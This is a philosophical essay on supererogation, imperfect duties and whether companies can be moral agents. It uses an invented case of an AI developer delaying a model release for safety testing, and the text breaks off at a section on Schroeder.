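# Can organisations do more than their duty? Moral agency, self-interest and restraint by developers of powerful technology

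## Duty, imperfect duty and acts beyond duty

Philosophers use the word supererogation for conduct that is good but that nobody has a duty to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the word to the Latin for paying out more than one owes. The usual examples are nearly all individuals, such as a bystander who runs into a burning house or a donor who gives a stranger a kidney. It is less clear whether an organisation can act this way or only ever serves its own interests. The question matters in practice for developers of artificial intelligence, who have at times held back systems they could have sold. People who argue about such restraint often agree on what the developer did but disagree about what kind of act it was, and moral philosophy has fairly exact terms for these kinds.

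An invented case will help to keep them apart. A developer has finished a model, and no law forbids its release. The safety staff would like two more months to test it and repair what they find. Two months of lost sales would cost 500 million dollars. The developer waits. One could give any of five verdicts on the delay:

- A perfect duty required it. A perfect duty fixes what its bearer must do, as a promise does.
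- It was one way of meeting an imperfect duty, which is a duty to hold an end, such as helping others, and which leaves some choice of when, how and how much.
- It was supererogatory: a morally good thing to do, but no wrong to leave undone.
- It was merely prudent. Waiting suited the developer's own interests, and there is nothing more to say for it.
- It was wrong, and the developer ought to have released the model.

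The story omits the facts needed to determine whether waiting was a duty. If the developer had promised a customer that it would finish the tests first, it had a perfect duty to wait. It had a similar duty if its staff already knew of a fault that would injure users. If the tests concerned a remote danger to nobody in particular, and the developer already did a good deal about such dangers in other ways, waiting was more likely an imperfect duty or an act beyond duty. If a buyer had offered an extra 600 million dollars for a tested model, waiting earned the developer 100 million dollars net and looks like ordinary business. If hospitals were counting on the model, and patients would die without it in those two months, the delay may have been wrong, however cautious it seemed.

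### Perfect and imperfect duties

*Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022), an article on Kant's ethics, distinguishes at least three ways philosophers have used the terms "perfect duty" and "imperfect duty". Early modern natural lawyers held that perfect duties were essential to human society and imperfect ones merely beneficial to it. Many modern liberal writers call a duty perfect when it is weighty and precise, and imperfect when it is less weighty, vaguer and more permissive. Kant's distinction, which is based on a test, matters most here.

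The test takes the principle on which a person proposes to act and asks whether it could be a principle for everyone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives the example of false promises. If everyone promised falsely, trust would collapse and nobody would believe a false promise. The principle cannot be imagined as universal without contradiction, so the duty to reject it is perfect. A world in which no one helps anyone can be imagined without contradiction. But a person who adopts the principle of never helping anybody has needs too, and she can defend it only by reasoning that her needs matter and other people's do not, which nobody else could accept as a reason. Because the problem lies in choosing this principle rather than in imagining it as universal, the duty to reject it is imperfect.

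A person can keep the duty against false promising towards everyone at once by making no false promises, but nobody can help everyone. An imperfect duty therefore takes more judgement, because the person who has it must decide whom to help and how to fit this in with everything else she must do. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* gives the example of three men sitting on separate rocks as the tide rises, with a rescuer who has time to reach only two. Because she must choose, none of the three can claim that she owes the rescue to him rather than to one of the others. On this reading, no one has a right that corresponds to an imperfect duty.

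In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant names two ends that are also duties, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. No single act permanently fulfils a duty to adopt an end, and a single omission need not break it. An agent breaks the duty by not having the end. A developer that holds the safety of other people as an end will show this somewhere, whether in its tests, its hiring, its published research or an occasional delay. If it shows this nowhere, it has failed in its duty, even though no one can identify when the failure occurred.

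Kant scholars have often pointed out that imperfect duties bind as firmly as perfect ones and differ only in how far the duty itself settles how to fulfil it. They disagree about whether imperfect duties also permit someone to stop. Thomas Hill, a leading interpreter of Kant, thinks they do. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, by contrast, assumes that nobody can say "I've done enough for now" without pointing to some other moral demand that takes precedence. Suppose that the developer already spends 300 million dollars a year on safety. If Hill is right, it may be able to say that it has done its share and that the two-month delay goes beyond its duty. If he is wrong, its past spending is not enough to justify refusing the delay, and it needs another reason, for instance that it owes the money to somebody.

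An imperfect duty can also leave no room for choice. If one person is stranded on the rocks and only one passer-by has a boat, her duty to help is still imperfect in kind, but it leaves her only one course of action. A developer is in the same position if it alone knows of a danger and can do nothing about it except wait. So a delay can fall under an imperfect duty without the developer being free to skip it.

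### Beyond duty

The modern discussion of supererogation began in 1958 with "Saints and Heroes", an essay by the philosopher J. O. Urmson that hardly uses the word. Pybus's *'Saints and Heroes'* (1982) is hostile to the essay but summarises its argument fairly. Urmson complained that moral theories recognised only three kinds of act: duties, permissible acts and wrongs. His examples of acts that don't fit include a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save others and a doctor volunteering to work in a plague-stricken city. These acts are not duties, because nobody could tell the other soldiers that they should have jumped, or reproach the doctors who stayed at home. They are clearly not wrong either. Calling them permissible is true but inadequate, because tying one's shoelaces is also permissible, and people rightly praise these acts. Urmson therefore wanted a fourth class. He saw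 duty as the minimum that people need in order to live together, which they can demand from one another like a debt, whereas they can admire but not demand acts that go beyond it.

Thirty years later Urmson regretted having brought the theological term into moral philosophy, because it had come to cover both heroic sacrifice and small acts of consideration, which he thought too different to belong in one class. Most writers kept the class anyway. Archer, in *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty*, reports general agreement on two conditions. The act must be optional, neither forbidden nor required by morality, and it must be better than the least that morality demands in the situation. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* states the second condition as a comparison between permissible acts: the soldier may jump or stand still, and jumping is better. Calling the delay supererogatory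 means that the developer could have released the model at once without doing wrong, but that waiting was better. Release could still have had bad results, since leaving a supererogatory act undone can have terrible results without wronging anyone.

Many writers, though not all, add that the act must cost the agent something, and they disagree about how much and compared with what. *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost* (Benn, 2017) gives the clearest answer. It defines the bare minimum as the permissible act that would cost the agent least. An act is optional in the relevant sense if it is permissible and costs her more than the bare minimum, or risks doing so. Suppose that someone finds 20 pounds with no obvious owner, gives 10 to charity and keeps 10. She is richer than before, but the gift cost her 10 pounds because she could permissibly have kept it all. By the same reasoning, the 500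 million dollars of lost sales are a cost even to a developer that ends the year with a large profit. Risking a cost is enough on this account, so a rescuer who jumps onto a railway line and climbs out unhurt has still gone beyond duty. The same is true of a developer that runs a real risk of losing 500 million dollars and then finds that customers reward its caution.

Archer rejects the claim that every supererogatory act involves a sacrifice, whether that means being worse off overall or only in some respect. David Heyd instead holds that the agent must intend to benefit others, and he doubts that impersonal institutions can meet this condition.

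These differences affect whether profitable restraint counts as supererogatory or merely prudent. In the version of the case where a buyer pays 600 million dollars extra for a tested model, suppose the tests also spare many users from harm. For Benn, the delay is then the cheapest permissible option, so it cannot be supererogatory. For Heyd, the answer depends on why the developer waited. On Archer's two conditions alone, the delay could count as supererogatory even though it was profitable. Whether a company's profit from its restraint rules out supererogation therefore depends on which account is used.

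People confuse imperfect duties with supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty, because both leave some freedom. But someone who never acts for the good of others violates an imperfect duty, while no duty requires supererogatory acts. Kant also understood imperfect duties as concerning the ends a person holds, whereas supererogation concerns particular acts. Some Kantians conclude that no quantity of charitable acts goes beyond the duty of charity, since all of them express the end that the duty prescribes. Douglas Portmore holds instead that an imperfect duty requires attitudes of a certain quality, and that a person goes beyond it by showing more compassion than a just person must have. His view seems closer to ordinary judgement, but it needs some account of how much compassion is enough.

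Pybus argues that no act is supererogatory. On her view, to praise someone morally, and mean it, is to say that people ought to be like that. They need not perform the same act, but they owe the exercise of the disposition behind it in whatever form their own lives call for. An agoraphobe who does a neighbour's shopping may be as brave as the soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Applied to the invented case, her argument means that anyone who praises the developer for waiting must think that other developers should be as ready to bear a loss for safety, though they need not each wait two months. If she is right, the developer owed even the delays that seemed to go beyond duty.

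Pybus's point about sincerity is a good one, but it does not fully establish her conclusion. "Ought" can either recommend or bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts telling a friend that she ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition with telling a colleague that he ought to attend the next faculty meeting. Praise for the soldier plainly involves the recommending "ought". Pybus needs the binding one, so she would have to show why failing to be as brave as possible is wrong and not merely less than ideal. Still, the encyclopedia concludes that neither side has a decisive argument, so the rest of the discussion has to allow that either could be right.

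A single act can both meet a duty and exceed it. Benn's example is a person who promises 100 pounds and hands over 200. Similarly, if a developer owed its users two weeks of testing and gave them two months, it did its duty and went beyond it. Optional acts can also create duties. Heyd treats making a promise as supererogatory, but once someone has made it she must keep it. A developer that freely pledges in January to test every model for two months does something optional, but in June it is obliged to do that testing. Optional acts may also limit what one can do next. Suppose two children are inside a burning house. Many philosophers think that a passer-by need not go in, given the danger, but that if she does go in and can bring out both children at no further risk, she must not leave with only one. If they are right, a developer that accepts the loss from a two-month delay, but omits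 a test that would add nothing to that loss and might save lives, could be doing wrong even though an immediate release would not have been wrong.

A company can do more than the law requires and still do only the least that morality allows, or less. In the invented case, no law forbids release, so the delay exceeds what the law demands on all five verdicts, including the verdict that the delay is wrong. An informal promise can create a perfect duty that no court would enforce. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* follows the Kant scholar Marcus Willaschek in holding that every duty of right, the kind that belongs to law, is perfect, but some perfect duties are not duties of right. The limits of law and the limits of duty are nevertheless defended in similar ways. Many philosophers would keep the law out of parts of morality because the value of a dutiful act lies partly in the agent's reasons for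 it. Defenders of supererogation similarly say that giving and forgiving would lose part of their value if morality demanded them.

### Agents and patients

A duty belongs to someone and is usually owed to someone. A moral agent is a being that can have duties and deserve praise or blame for what it does. A moral patient is a being to whom agents owe duties for its own sake. Most adults are both. A newborn is a patient but not yet an agent, and on most views a dog is also a patient but not an agent. A painting is neither, so a vandal who slashes one wrongs its owner or the public, not the painting itself.

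In the delay case, the moral patients are the people an early release might injure and the people who would suffer from the wait. If the developer promised one of them that it would finish the tests, an early release wrongs that person in particular. If it has only an imperfect duty to protect people in general, none of them is entitled to the two-month delay, but the developer may still do wrong by never protecting anyone.

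Most of the verdicts make sense only if the developer is itself a moral agent. If it cannot bear a duty, it cannot breach, fulfil or go beyond one. Only prudence is possible without moral agency, since a fox can be prudent. Imagining a single owner who makes every decision and bears the whole loss avoids the difficulty. But real developers are companies, whose directors, staff and investors may want different things. It is a further question whether a company can bear duties of its own as a group agent, meaning an organisation whose decision procedure gives it aims, judgements and decisions that can differ from those of its members.

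## Can an organisation be a moral agent?

When a developer holds back a model for two months, it can be hard to attribute the decision to one person. The safety staff report what they found, the finance department estimates the lost sales, an executive makes a recommendation and the board votes. Several of these people may have wanted to release the model at once. People still say that the company decided to wait. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that such statements can be literally true.

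French's argument rests on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes this structure as an organisational flow chart and a set of decision-making rules. The flow chart sets out who holds which post and who reports to whom, and the rules determine when a decision counts as the corporation's. If three directors agree over dinner to delay a model, they don't commit the company to the delay, but they do if they cast the same three votes at a board meeting. The structure combines the intentions and acts of many people into one corporate decision, so it is true both that three people raised their hands and that the company decided to wait, and both describe the same event.

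French concluded that corporations are moral persons. Critics in the 1980s replied that corporations cannot be moral persons, because persons have rights and it would be absurd to give a corporation the rights of a human being. According to *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper by the philosopher Leffler, French eventually gave up the original version of his view, and he and others came to accept that something can be a moral agent without being a person. On this view, a company might have duties without having a person's rights.

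### A board that disagrees with its directors

Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose *Group Agency* (2011) is an influential defence of the view that groups can be agents, pointed out that there is often no straightforward way to combine individual directors' decisions into a decision by the board. This is a difficulty for a sceptic who accepts French's flow chart but says that a board's decision is only the sum of its directors' decisions. Suppose a developer has three directors. They agree that the company should withhold a model if it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and otherwise release it, but they disagree about the facts.

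| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think the model is dangerous, and two think its safeguards are inadequate. Only A thinks both, so only A wants to withhold it. If the board decides all three questions by majority vote, it will conclude that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are inadequate and that it should go on sale, which contradicts the rule that every director accepts. To avoid this contradiction, the board can vote on the conclusion alone and release the model, but then it has no agreed findings to explain the release. Or it can vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, but then it withholds the model even though most directors think it should be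 released.

This result is not especially rare. Three directors can answer the two factual questions in 64 combinations. In six of them, a vote on the premises leads to withholding even though most directors oppose it. If every answer were a coin toss, this would happen about 9 per cent of the time, and nearly a quarter of the time on very large boards. Real directors read the same reports and listen to one another, so the true frequency could be higher or lower.

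With a third premise, the board can reach a decision that every director opposes. Suppose the directors also require, before withholding the model, that no rival already sells an equivalent. Each director now doubts a different premise and accepts the other two. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the board withholds the model, although all three directors, asked separately, would release it.

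A board's earlier decisions can also constrain its later ones. A board might resolve in January that models of a certain power are dangerous, accept an audit in March that finds the safeguards inadequate, and have to decide in June whether to release such a model. It must then either withhold the model, as its earlier resolutions imply, or disown one of them. A company that wants to keep its contracts and explain itself coherently to regulators will often withhold it, and the directors will then be acting on the company's judgement rather than their own.

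List and Pettit take cases like these to show that a group can have judgements of its own. List later defines an agent as anything that has representations of how the world is and of how it would like the world to be, and can act on the two together. He applies this definition literally to firms, courts and states. According to Fourie, he does so because social scientists describe such bodies as pursuing goals and could not otherwise make sense of what they do.

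The voting example shows less than some of its supporters claim. It shows that we cannot infer the board's answer to a question from the directors' answers to the same question. The board's answer still depends entirely on the directors, since A could have changed the outcome by changing one vote. The example also does not show that the board is a moral agent. Moral agency takes more than representing the world, wanting things and acting accordingly, since a cat does all of these and nobody thinks that it has duties.

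### The case that only people act

Manuel Velasquez, the most persistent critic of corporate moral agency, denies that there is any corporate action. He holds that actions always originate in a corporation's members. The corporation carries out their intentions and to some extent shapes them, but it has none of its own. In later work he distinguished intrinsic intentionality from as-if intentionality. A person's beliefs and purposes are intrinsic because they exist in a conscious mind. When people say a car "doesn't want to start", they attribute as-if intentions to it by analogy. A legal system can also attribute as-if intentions by decree, when it announces that it will treat a company as though it had them.

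David Rönnegard, who wrote *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), has made a similar case with Velasquez. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm summarise the sceptics' answer to arguments like List and Pettit's in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*. Somebody designed the voting procedure and the members accepted its results, and the sceptics say that only these individual choices matter morally. On this view, customers who say that an airline treated a passenger disgracefully are using the airline's name as shorthand for many statements about the people who work there.

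This is a good answer in the case of the three directors. B and C did not want to withhold the model, but they knew that the board would decide by voting on the premises, and they took part. One can ask whether each director voted carefully and whether the rule was sensible. Once every director has answered for that, it is not obvious that the company has anything left to answer for.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has behaved well. Suppose that all three directors voted honestly on good evidence and the rule was reasonable, but the board withheld a model that hospitals needed, and patients died as a result. Pettit calls this kind of gap a responsibility deficit, because the harm came from a decision but blaming individuals doesn't fully account for it. Patricia Werhane, an early writer on business ethics, argued similarly that unless corporations can bear moral responsibility,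 they are "let off the moral hook" for practices that nobody can trace to the people who created them.

Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, object to this way of arguing. They say that Werhane and Pettit beg the question by starting from the need to hold somebody responsible and inferring that something exists that can be responsible. Wanting a culprit does not prove that there is one, and the hospital deaths may simply have been a tragedy. Caulfield and Laufer complain that people on various sides have used corporate moral agency as a means to ends they had already chosen, though they do not claim that the idea itself is implausible. They cite Ian Maitland's warning that company insiders can exploit the confusion, and they quote an earlier critic of Werhane, Jan Garrett, who saw liberals and egalitarians on one side of the dispute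 and conservatives and libertarians on the other.

Their proposed remedy is to ask what corporations are responsible for before anything has gone wrong. This seems right, and it gives defenders of corporate agency a better argument than the responsibility deficit, because it doesn't depend on looking for someone to blame. Suppose a developer promises a customer that it will finish two months of tests, but every director who approved the promise has left by the time the tests are due. The former directors cannot keep the promise because they no longer run the company, and the new directors never made it. Yet the new directors do seem to have a duty to see that the tests take place. The natural explanation is that the company owes the tests and the new directors now act for the company.

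Velasquez could reply that the new directors took on the old commitments when they accepted their posts, and that the company's promise exists only by decree, as its legal intentions do. That may be enough for an enforceable contract. It works less well for an informal assurance that no court would recognise, because no legal decree has made the assurance binding. The sceptic then has to say that a moral convention makes it binding instead, and that people who join a board inherit their predecessors' moral obligations. This position is coherent, but it gives individuals duties that make sense only by reference to what the company did. The sceptic and List therefore disagree mainly about what a company is, and much less about what its directors ought to do.

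### What a moral agent needs

Toni Erskine, a theorist of ethics in international politics, has set out what an organisation needs if it is to be a moral agent and not merely an agent. Her starting point is a set of capacities. A moral agent can deliberate, understand the probable results of its actions, evaluate its reasons and act on what it concludes. She takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill the observation that human beings do all of this imperfectly. People have limited knowledge and limited powers of reasoning, they depend on others, and they count as moral agents anyway. The threshold cannot be very high, then, and an organisation need not resemble a person in every way to reach it. On Erskine's account it must have:

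- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
- a decision-making structure that can commit it to a course different from the one some or all of its members favour, and that allows it to examine its own reasons;
- ways of turning its decisions into action;
- an identity that lasts over time;
- a conception of itself as a unit.

The voting example shows how a company can commit itself to something its members do not favour, but not that a company can examine its reasons. For this, Erskine points to institutional learning, in which an organisation reviews its past conduct against its own goals or outsiders' expectations, then changes its rules, procedures or culture. A developer does this when it finds that its tests missed a fault, works out why, and rewrites the tests.

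Most states, multinational companies and non-governmental organisations meet Erskine's conditions. States are her main example, and even realist scholars, who think that states pursue only their own interests, accept that states deliberate and decide. The G7 and the G20 do not meet them, because they have no formal procedure for deciding and acting as a body. Neither does "the international community", to which governments tend to assign duties that they do not want themselves. Under these conditions, a developer can have a duty to test its models, but "the AI industry" cannot unless its companies create an organisation that can decide on their behalf.

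Erskine holds that organisations are moral agents but not moral patients. They cannot feel pain and are valuable only for what they do for others, so nobody owes them anything for their own sake. But their members are moral patients, which limits what one may do to the organisation. A fine that destroys a developer also puts blameless employees out of work and may harm customers who relied on the product. If an organisation cannot suffer, it is also unclear whether a duty can ever be too demanding for it, a question the philosopher Stephanie Collins has discussed.

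Erskine's term "moral agent of restraint" comes close to the subject of withheld technology. It applies to anything that has the capacities of a moral agent and some influence over decisions to go to war or over conduct in war. Examples include soldiers, political leaders, most states and, potentially, the United Nations and NATO. She insists that no existing AI system qualifies, and that a commander who defers to a targeting program remains responsible for the shot.

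Erskine does not apply the term "agent of restraint" to companies that hold back products, but the extension is modest. A developer with a finished model can deliberate about its release and has the power to stop it. But developers have nothing like the just war tradition, the centuries-old body of principles, now partly law, on when soldiers and states must hold back. A developer can therefore be an agent of restraint in Erskine's sense even though nobody agrees how much restraint it owes. Erskine also holds that an agent can be blamed for failing to act only if it was free to act. A state with neither the resources nor the independence to influence its neighbours has an excuse, and a developer might have one too if its investors would dismiss the board as soon as it announced a delay.

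### Duties without consciousness

Erskine's conditions do not mention consciousness, and many people will see this as a gap. The philosopher Kendy Hess defends the omission in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), arguing that a firm can be a Kantian moral agent without being conscious.

Kant's test examines the principle behind an action, which he called a maxim, and a company can have a maxim in writing. Suppose a developer's policy is to announce safety tests to win customers, and to skip them whenever a rival is about to release. A review committee sees that the policy fails Kant's test for the same reason as false promising, and the board strikes it out. The company has now adopted a maxim, tested it and rejected it. The people on the committee were conscious, but the company did not need a consciousness of its own, just as a board of three directors does not need a fourth mind to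 reach a decision that none of them favours.

*Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, by Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, describes two papers by other Kantians that reach opposite conclusions on this question. Amy MacArthur notes that Kant treated the state as a moral person subject to the moral law. She argues that members of a group can deliberate from the group's standpoint rather than their own and arrive at a maxim whose author is the group, so that the group also bears moral responsibility. Tobey Scharding replies that responsibility, for a Kantian, is inalienable, so a corporation cannot take over responsibility for what its members do. She would break a business decision into individual contributions and test each one, and she applies this method to the fake-accounts scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo.

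Scharding's method suits that kind of case, in which many employees each did something they could have recognised as wrong. It is less useful when no individual contribution was wrong. In the example with three premises, each director acted on the unobjectionable maxim of voting honestly on every question. If the board was wrong to withhold the model, the mistake lies in a combination of judgements that no single director held.

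Leffler objects that companies are not conscious, and compares them to zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. It winces and says "ouch" but feels nothing. Leffler thinks companies have internal states that function like beliefs and desires but do not experience them. On this view, a state is mental only if its owner could experience it, so companies only mimic ordinary human agents.

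Leffler supports the diagnosis by arguing that anyone with a human type of psychology deserves a certain kind of moral concern, and that companies do not deserve it. This concern includes respect for political autonomy, equal weight for their welfare, and fair punishment. Few people would give a company the vote, count its welfare equally with a human being's, or feel that an excessively harsh fine had wronged the company itself. If most people are right about this, companies are not agents of the human type. By contrast, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, suitably organised groups are probably conscious, and Kenneth Silver argues that companies may deserve moral consideration. Leffler is more confident that these conclusions are false than he is of any theory of mind that leads to them.

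This is mainly an argument about moral patients rather than a refutation of Hess, and Leffler says it leaves the moral agency of companies "mostly untouched". It might still be appropriate to praise or blame a zombie with the right internal workings. Leffler doubts only that real companies have those workings by default, because the ability to form and test a maxim has to be built. Where a company lacks this ability, he recommends blaming it as if it had it, because blame may push the people inside the company to set up the offices and procedures it lacks. Parents similarly tell a small child that she was wrong to eat the sweets, knowing that she could not resist them, because this helps her become someone who can.

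The remaining disagreement is about whether responding to a reason requires conscious experience. If it does, Velasquez is right and companies have only as-if duties. Consciousness is irrelevant if it is enough that the reason reliably changes what the company does, and does so because it is a reason. The voting example cannot settle this, since a board whose members had no conscious experience would vote in the same way.

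### Answering to other people

Morrison and colleagues try to avoid this dispute, which they do not expect either side to win, by looking at how people hold one another responsible. Their opening example is United Airlines Flight 3411. In April 2017, David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured while being forcibly removed from the aircraft. The airline at first tried to blame him, and this attempt to deny responsibility provoked much of the anger that followed. Unlike someone indignant at a hurricane, the public expected an answer from United.

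They build on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that a moral agent is someone who can take part in an exchange where one person makes a claim on another, and the other recognises her standing to make it. From this they derive three conditions for a company to be a moral agent. People must be able to feel attitudes such as resentment and indignation towards the company itself (the attitude condition). They must be able to start a dialogue with it by expressing these attitudes (the address condition). And the company must be able to acknowledge the moral authority of the people who address it (the authority condition).

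Each condition has practical consequences. One can speak to a person anywhere, but to a company only through a forum such as a complaints form, a court, the press or social media. Everyone with a claim, or someone representing them, must be able to use at least one of these, so a company that listens only at shareholder meetings does not qualify. The forum must also connect to the company's decision-making. Hiring someone to read complaints on Twitter is not enough if that person has no duty to pass them upwards.

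Authority is the hardest condition to meet. The company must give weight to a person's claim because it is hers, and not only because ignoring her might hurt sales. It must also be able to see its conduct as she would, and to respond by either justifying what it did or admitting fault, making amends and committing itself to act differently. Suppose that users ask a developer to repair a fault before it releases its next model. The developer recognises their authority if it waits because they are entitled to ask, but treats them as a business risk if it waits because bad publicity would cost more than the delay. Outsiders see the same delay in both cases. Morrison and colleagues suggest looking at the reasons that a company gives over time and, more reliably, at its daily operations.

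Some critics think the attitude condition already rules companies out. Amy Sepinwall holds that the point of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel guilt, which a company cannot feel. David Shoemaker argues that angry blame demands remorse, that remorse is painful, and that without the pain the victim can never be sure an apology is sincere. Morrison and colleagues answer that nobody can be certain of another person's sincerity either. People rely on credible signals, and a company can give one by paying compensation and changing its rules. This answers the worry about sincerity fairly well, but it is a weaker reply to the view that the wrongdoer's pain is part of what blame is for. Morrison and colleagues concede that Sepinwall's argument would be strong if punishment is intrinsic to blame.

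They do not claim that any actual company meets their conditions. On their account, a company that defends every decision by pointing to profit may be unable to recognise anyone's moral authority, in which case it resembles a psychopath and is not a moral agent. Or it may be able to recognise that authority and choose not to, in which case it is behaving immorally. The realist view, that organisations act only from self-interest whatever they say, can therefore mean either that companies are not moral agents or that they are bad ones, and the two cases call for different responses.

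Their example of the first possibility is awkward for them. They imagine ImpactCo, a charity that runs good schools in poor countries and has a culture of protecting its operations above all else. It learns that a member of staff has sexually abused pupils, judges that the truth is unlikely to come out, and conceals the abuse to protect its image. On their account, because ImpactCo can see the children only as a threat to its mission, it fails the authority condition and is not a moral agent. Most people would think ImpactCo was about as blameworthy as an organisation can be, and would not accept that its culture excuses it.

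Morrison and colleagues soften the result by separating punishment from blame. People train dogs without thinking they are moral agents, and in their view courts mostly punish companies for the same reason, to change how they behave. A company therefore cannot avoid punishment by avoiding moral agency, and its officers are moral agents whether or not the company is. But people made ImpactCo's culture and could change it, for better or worse, so whether an organisation is a moral agent is partly a matter of policy.

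### Companies that dismantle their own judgement

*Dealing with corporations' ability to undermine their own moral capacity*, an essay written for graduate course applications, objects to ordinary ways of holding companies responsible because a company can remove its own moral capacity more easily than a person can. The essay defines moral capacity as including the ability to learn the consequences of one's actions, to reason about whether those actions are wrong, and to act on that reasoning. In a company, these abilities depend on research teams, reporting lines and committees, which the company can remove and later restore. Companies have nothing like the biological growth and upbringing that give most people a conscience whether they want one or not.

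If people blame and punish a company more severely when it knew about a harm, a self-interested company will stop researching harms, because the research makes its position worse. The essay's example is Instagram, whose internal researchers reported harm to teenagers' mental health.

Invented figures can illustrate how strong a developer's incentive to avoid studying the harms of its products can be. A developer spends 5 million dollars a year on this research, which lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. The penalty for an accident is 300 million dollars if the company had studied the danger and 100 million if it had not. With the research, the developer's expected yearly cost is 5 million plus 6 per cent of 300 million, or 23 million. Without it, the expected cost is 10 per cent of 100 million, or 10 million. Ending the research therefore saves the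 developer 13 million dollars a year on average, but makes accidents more likely.

Garrath Williams, whose work Mansell and colleagues describe, has noticed the related oddity that if blame depends on capability, a company with second-rate executives in a badly regulated country is less to blame for its misdeeds than a well-run competitor. He concludes that theorists are wrong to think about culpability in the abstract, and that one purpose of regulation is to give companies the capacity to act responsibly.

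The essay proposes several changes that are meant to work together. Companies would have a duty to maintain an appropriate level of moral capacity. The law would require a minimum level before a company could incorporate, so that every company could at least understand this duty. Companies would also be strictly liable for harm, meaning that penalties would apply whether or not the company had the capacity to know better. A company that had dismantled its moral capacity would then face the ordinary penalty for the harm and an additional penalty for the dismantling.

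Strict liability helps in the invented case if the penalty is high enough. At 300 million dollars per accident, the developer pays an expected 23 million with the research and 30 million without it, so it keeps the research. At 100 million per accident, it pays an expected 11 million with the research and 10 million without it, so it closes the research. Treating the informed and the ignorant company equally is therefore not always enough, and the extra penalty for dismantling is needed in such cases.

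Blame is a separate question from sanctions. A company that closes its research because the early results are alarming still has its moral capacity when it does so. We can blame it for that decision and for the kinds of harm it could then foresee, much as we blame a drunk driver for a crash he was in no state to avoid. The objection is much weaker here, because the company is still to blame for what it did earlier. It may escape some blame, though, since nobody can say that it knew about a particular danger that the research never had time to find.

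It is harder to blame a company that lost its capacity gradually, through small budget cuts that each had an innocent explanation, because there is no decision to blame it for. It is also harder if the company never had the capacity, because then it was never a moral agent. According to the essay, de Haan (2023) would treat a company without the capacity as an object of policy until someone restores the capacity, after which the company can answer for having let it lapse. That works for a company that once had the capacity. If it never did, it seems better to blame the founders and directors who built it that way, and Velasquez would say that they were the only ones who could ever be blamed.

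A company that really has dismantled its ability to respond to moral reasons cannot earn moral credit either, a loss that the financial calculation omits. It might still delay a dangerous model, but only because the delay was profitable, so the delay could not count as fulfilling a duty or going beyond one. A company that wants the public to praise its restraint has to keep the research, reporting lines and committees that also expose it to blame. The essay suggests that how much of this it must keep depends on how much harm its actions could do and on its resources, so a large AI developer would have to keep far more than a small firm that makes accounting software.

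## Can a company have imperfect duties?

If a company can have duties of its own, it is easy to see how it could have to repay a debt or keep a promise. Imperfect duties are harder to attribute to it because they require it to hold an end, such as helping others, and people usually set up companies for other ends. The developer in the invented case exists to build and sell models. It is not obvious that the company must also care about the safety of strangers, or that its managers may give up 500 million dollars in sales to protect them.

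### The same duties as people

Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, argue that group agents can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, and that these obligations weigh as heavily on groups. They discuss six kinds: keeping promises, not causing harm, giving up the benefits of injustice, being partial to those one is close to, helping people in need and putting right past wrongs. For each, they ask what must be true of an agent for it to have that kind of obligation. Keeping a promise seems difficult for companies because the agent must still exist when the promise is due, and companies merge and split. They answer that individuals can lose their identity too, though less often and less visibly.

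Helping people in need is the standard example of an imperfect duty, and one of the easier ones to apply to companies. It requires only that somebody needs help and that the agent can provide it, and companies can often provide far more than any individual. So a company can apparently have at least one imperfect duty.

The argument has a small gap, because Collins and Lawford-Smith discuss only obligations to act and set aside obligations to think or feel, while imperfect duties in Kant's sense concern ends. But on their account, moral reasons can play the role of desires in a group's decisions. If a developer's board must weigh the safety of outsiders before it approves any release, and doing so sometimes changes its decision, the company has safety as an end in this functional sense.

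Collins and Lawford-Smith also consider whether a company's purpose limits what it can be morally required to do. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks an art gallery should not spend its funds on the global poor, because its donors gave the money for something else. Similarly, an oil company may seem to have no duty to abandon oil for green energy, even if it could. Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that people also have ends that are central to who they are, such as being a devoted parent, and that moral duties may not thwart those either. The opposite worry is that companies can be required to do more because they feel no loss. Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that the members feel it, as supporters would if their football team changed its fundamental aims.

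The comparison with a parent is not fully convincing. A person has some moral freedom to pursue her own projects partly because her life matters to her, and a company has no life that matters to it. If Erskine is right that nobody owes an organisation anything for its own sake, a company's purpose deserves protection only because employees, customers and investors rely on it. A two-month delay would hardly disturb their plans in the way that closing the company would. The developer therefore cannot justify refusing the delay merely by pointing out that it was founded to sell models.

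A further objection is that members have to give twice. A shareholder who already gives a tenth of her income to charity loses part of her dividend when the company also helps somebody. Collins and Lawford-Smith deny that her individual obligations always come first. If the stakes for the group are high enough, its obligation should take priority over her promise to meet a friend for lunch. They accept that a group has no obligation, or has an excuse, when every member has already done as much as morality can demand, but few companies have only shareholders who have done that much.

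### Duties that belong to groups first

In *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, Schroeder (2013) reverses the usual order of explanation by proposing that groups are the primary bearers of imperfect duties and that individuals share in them as members.

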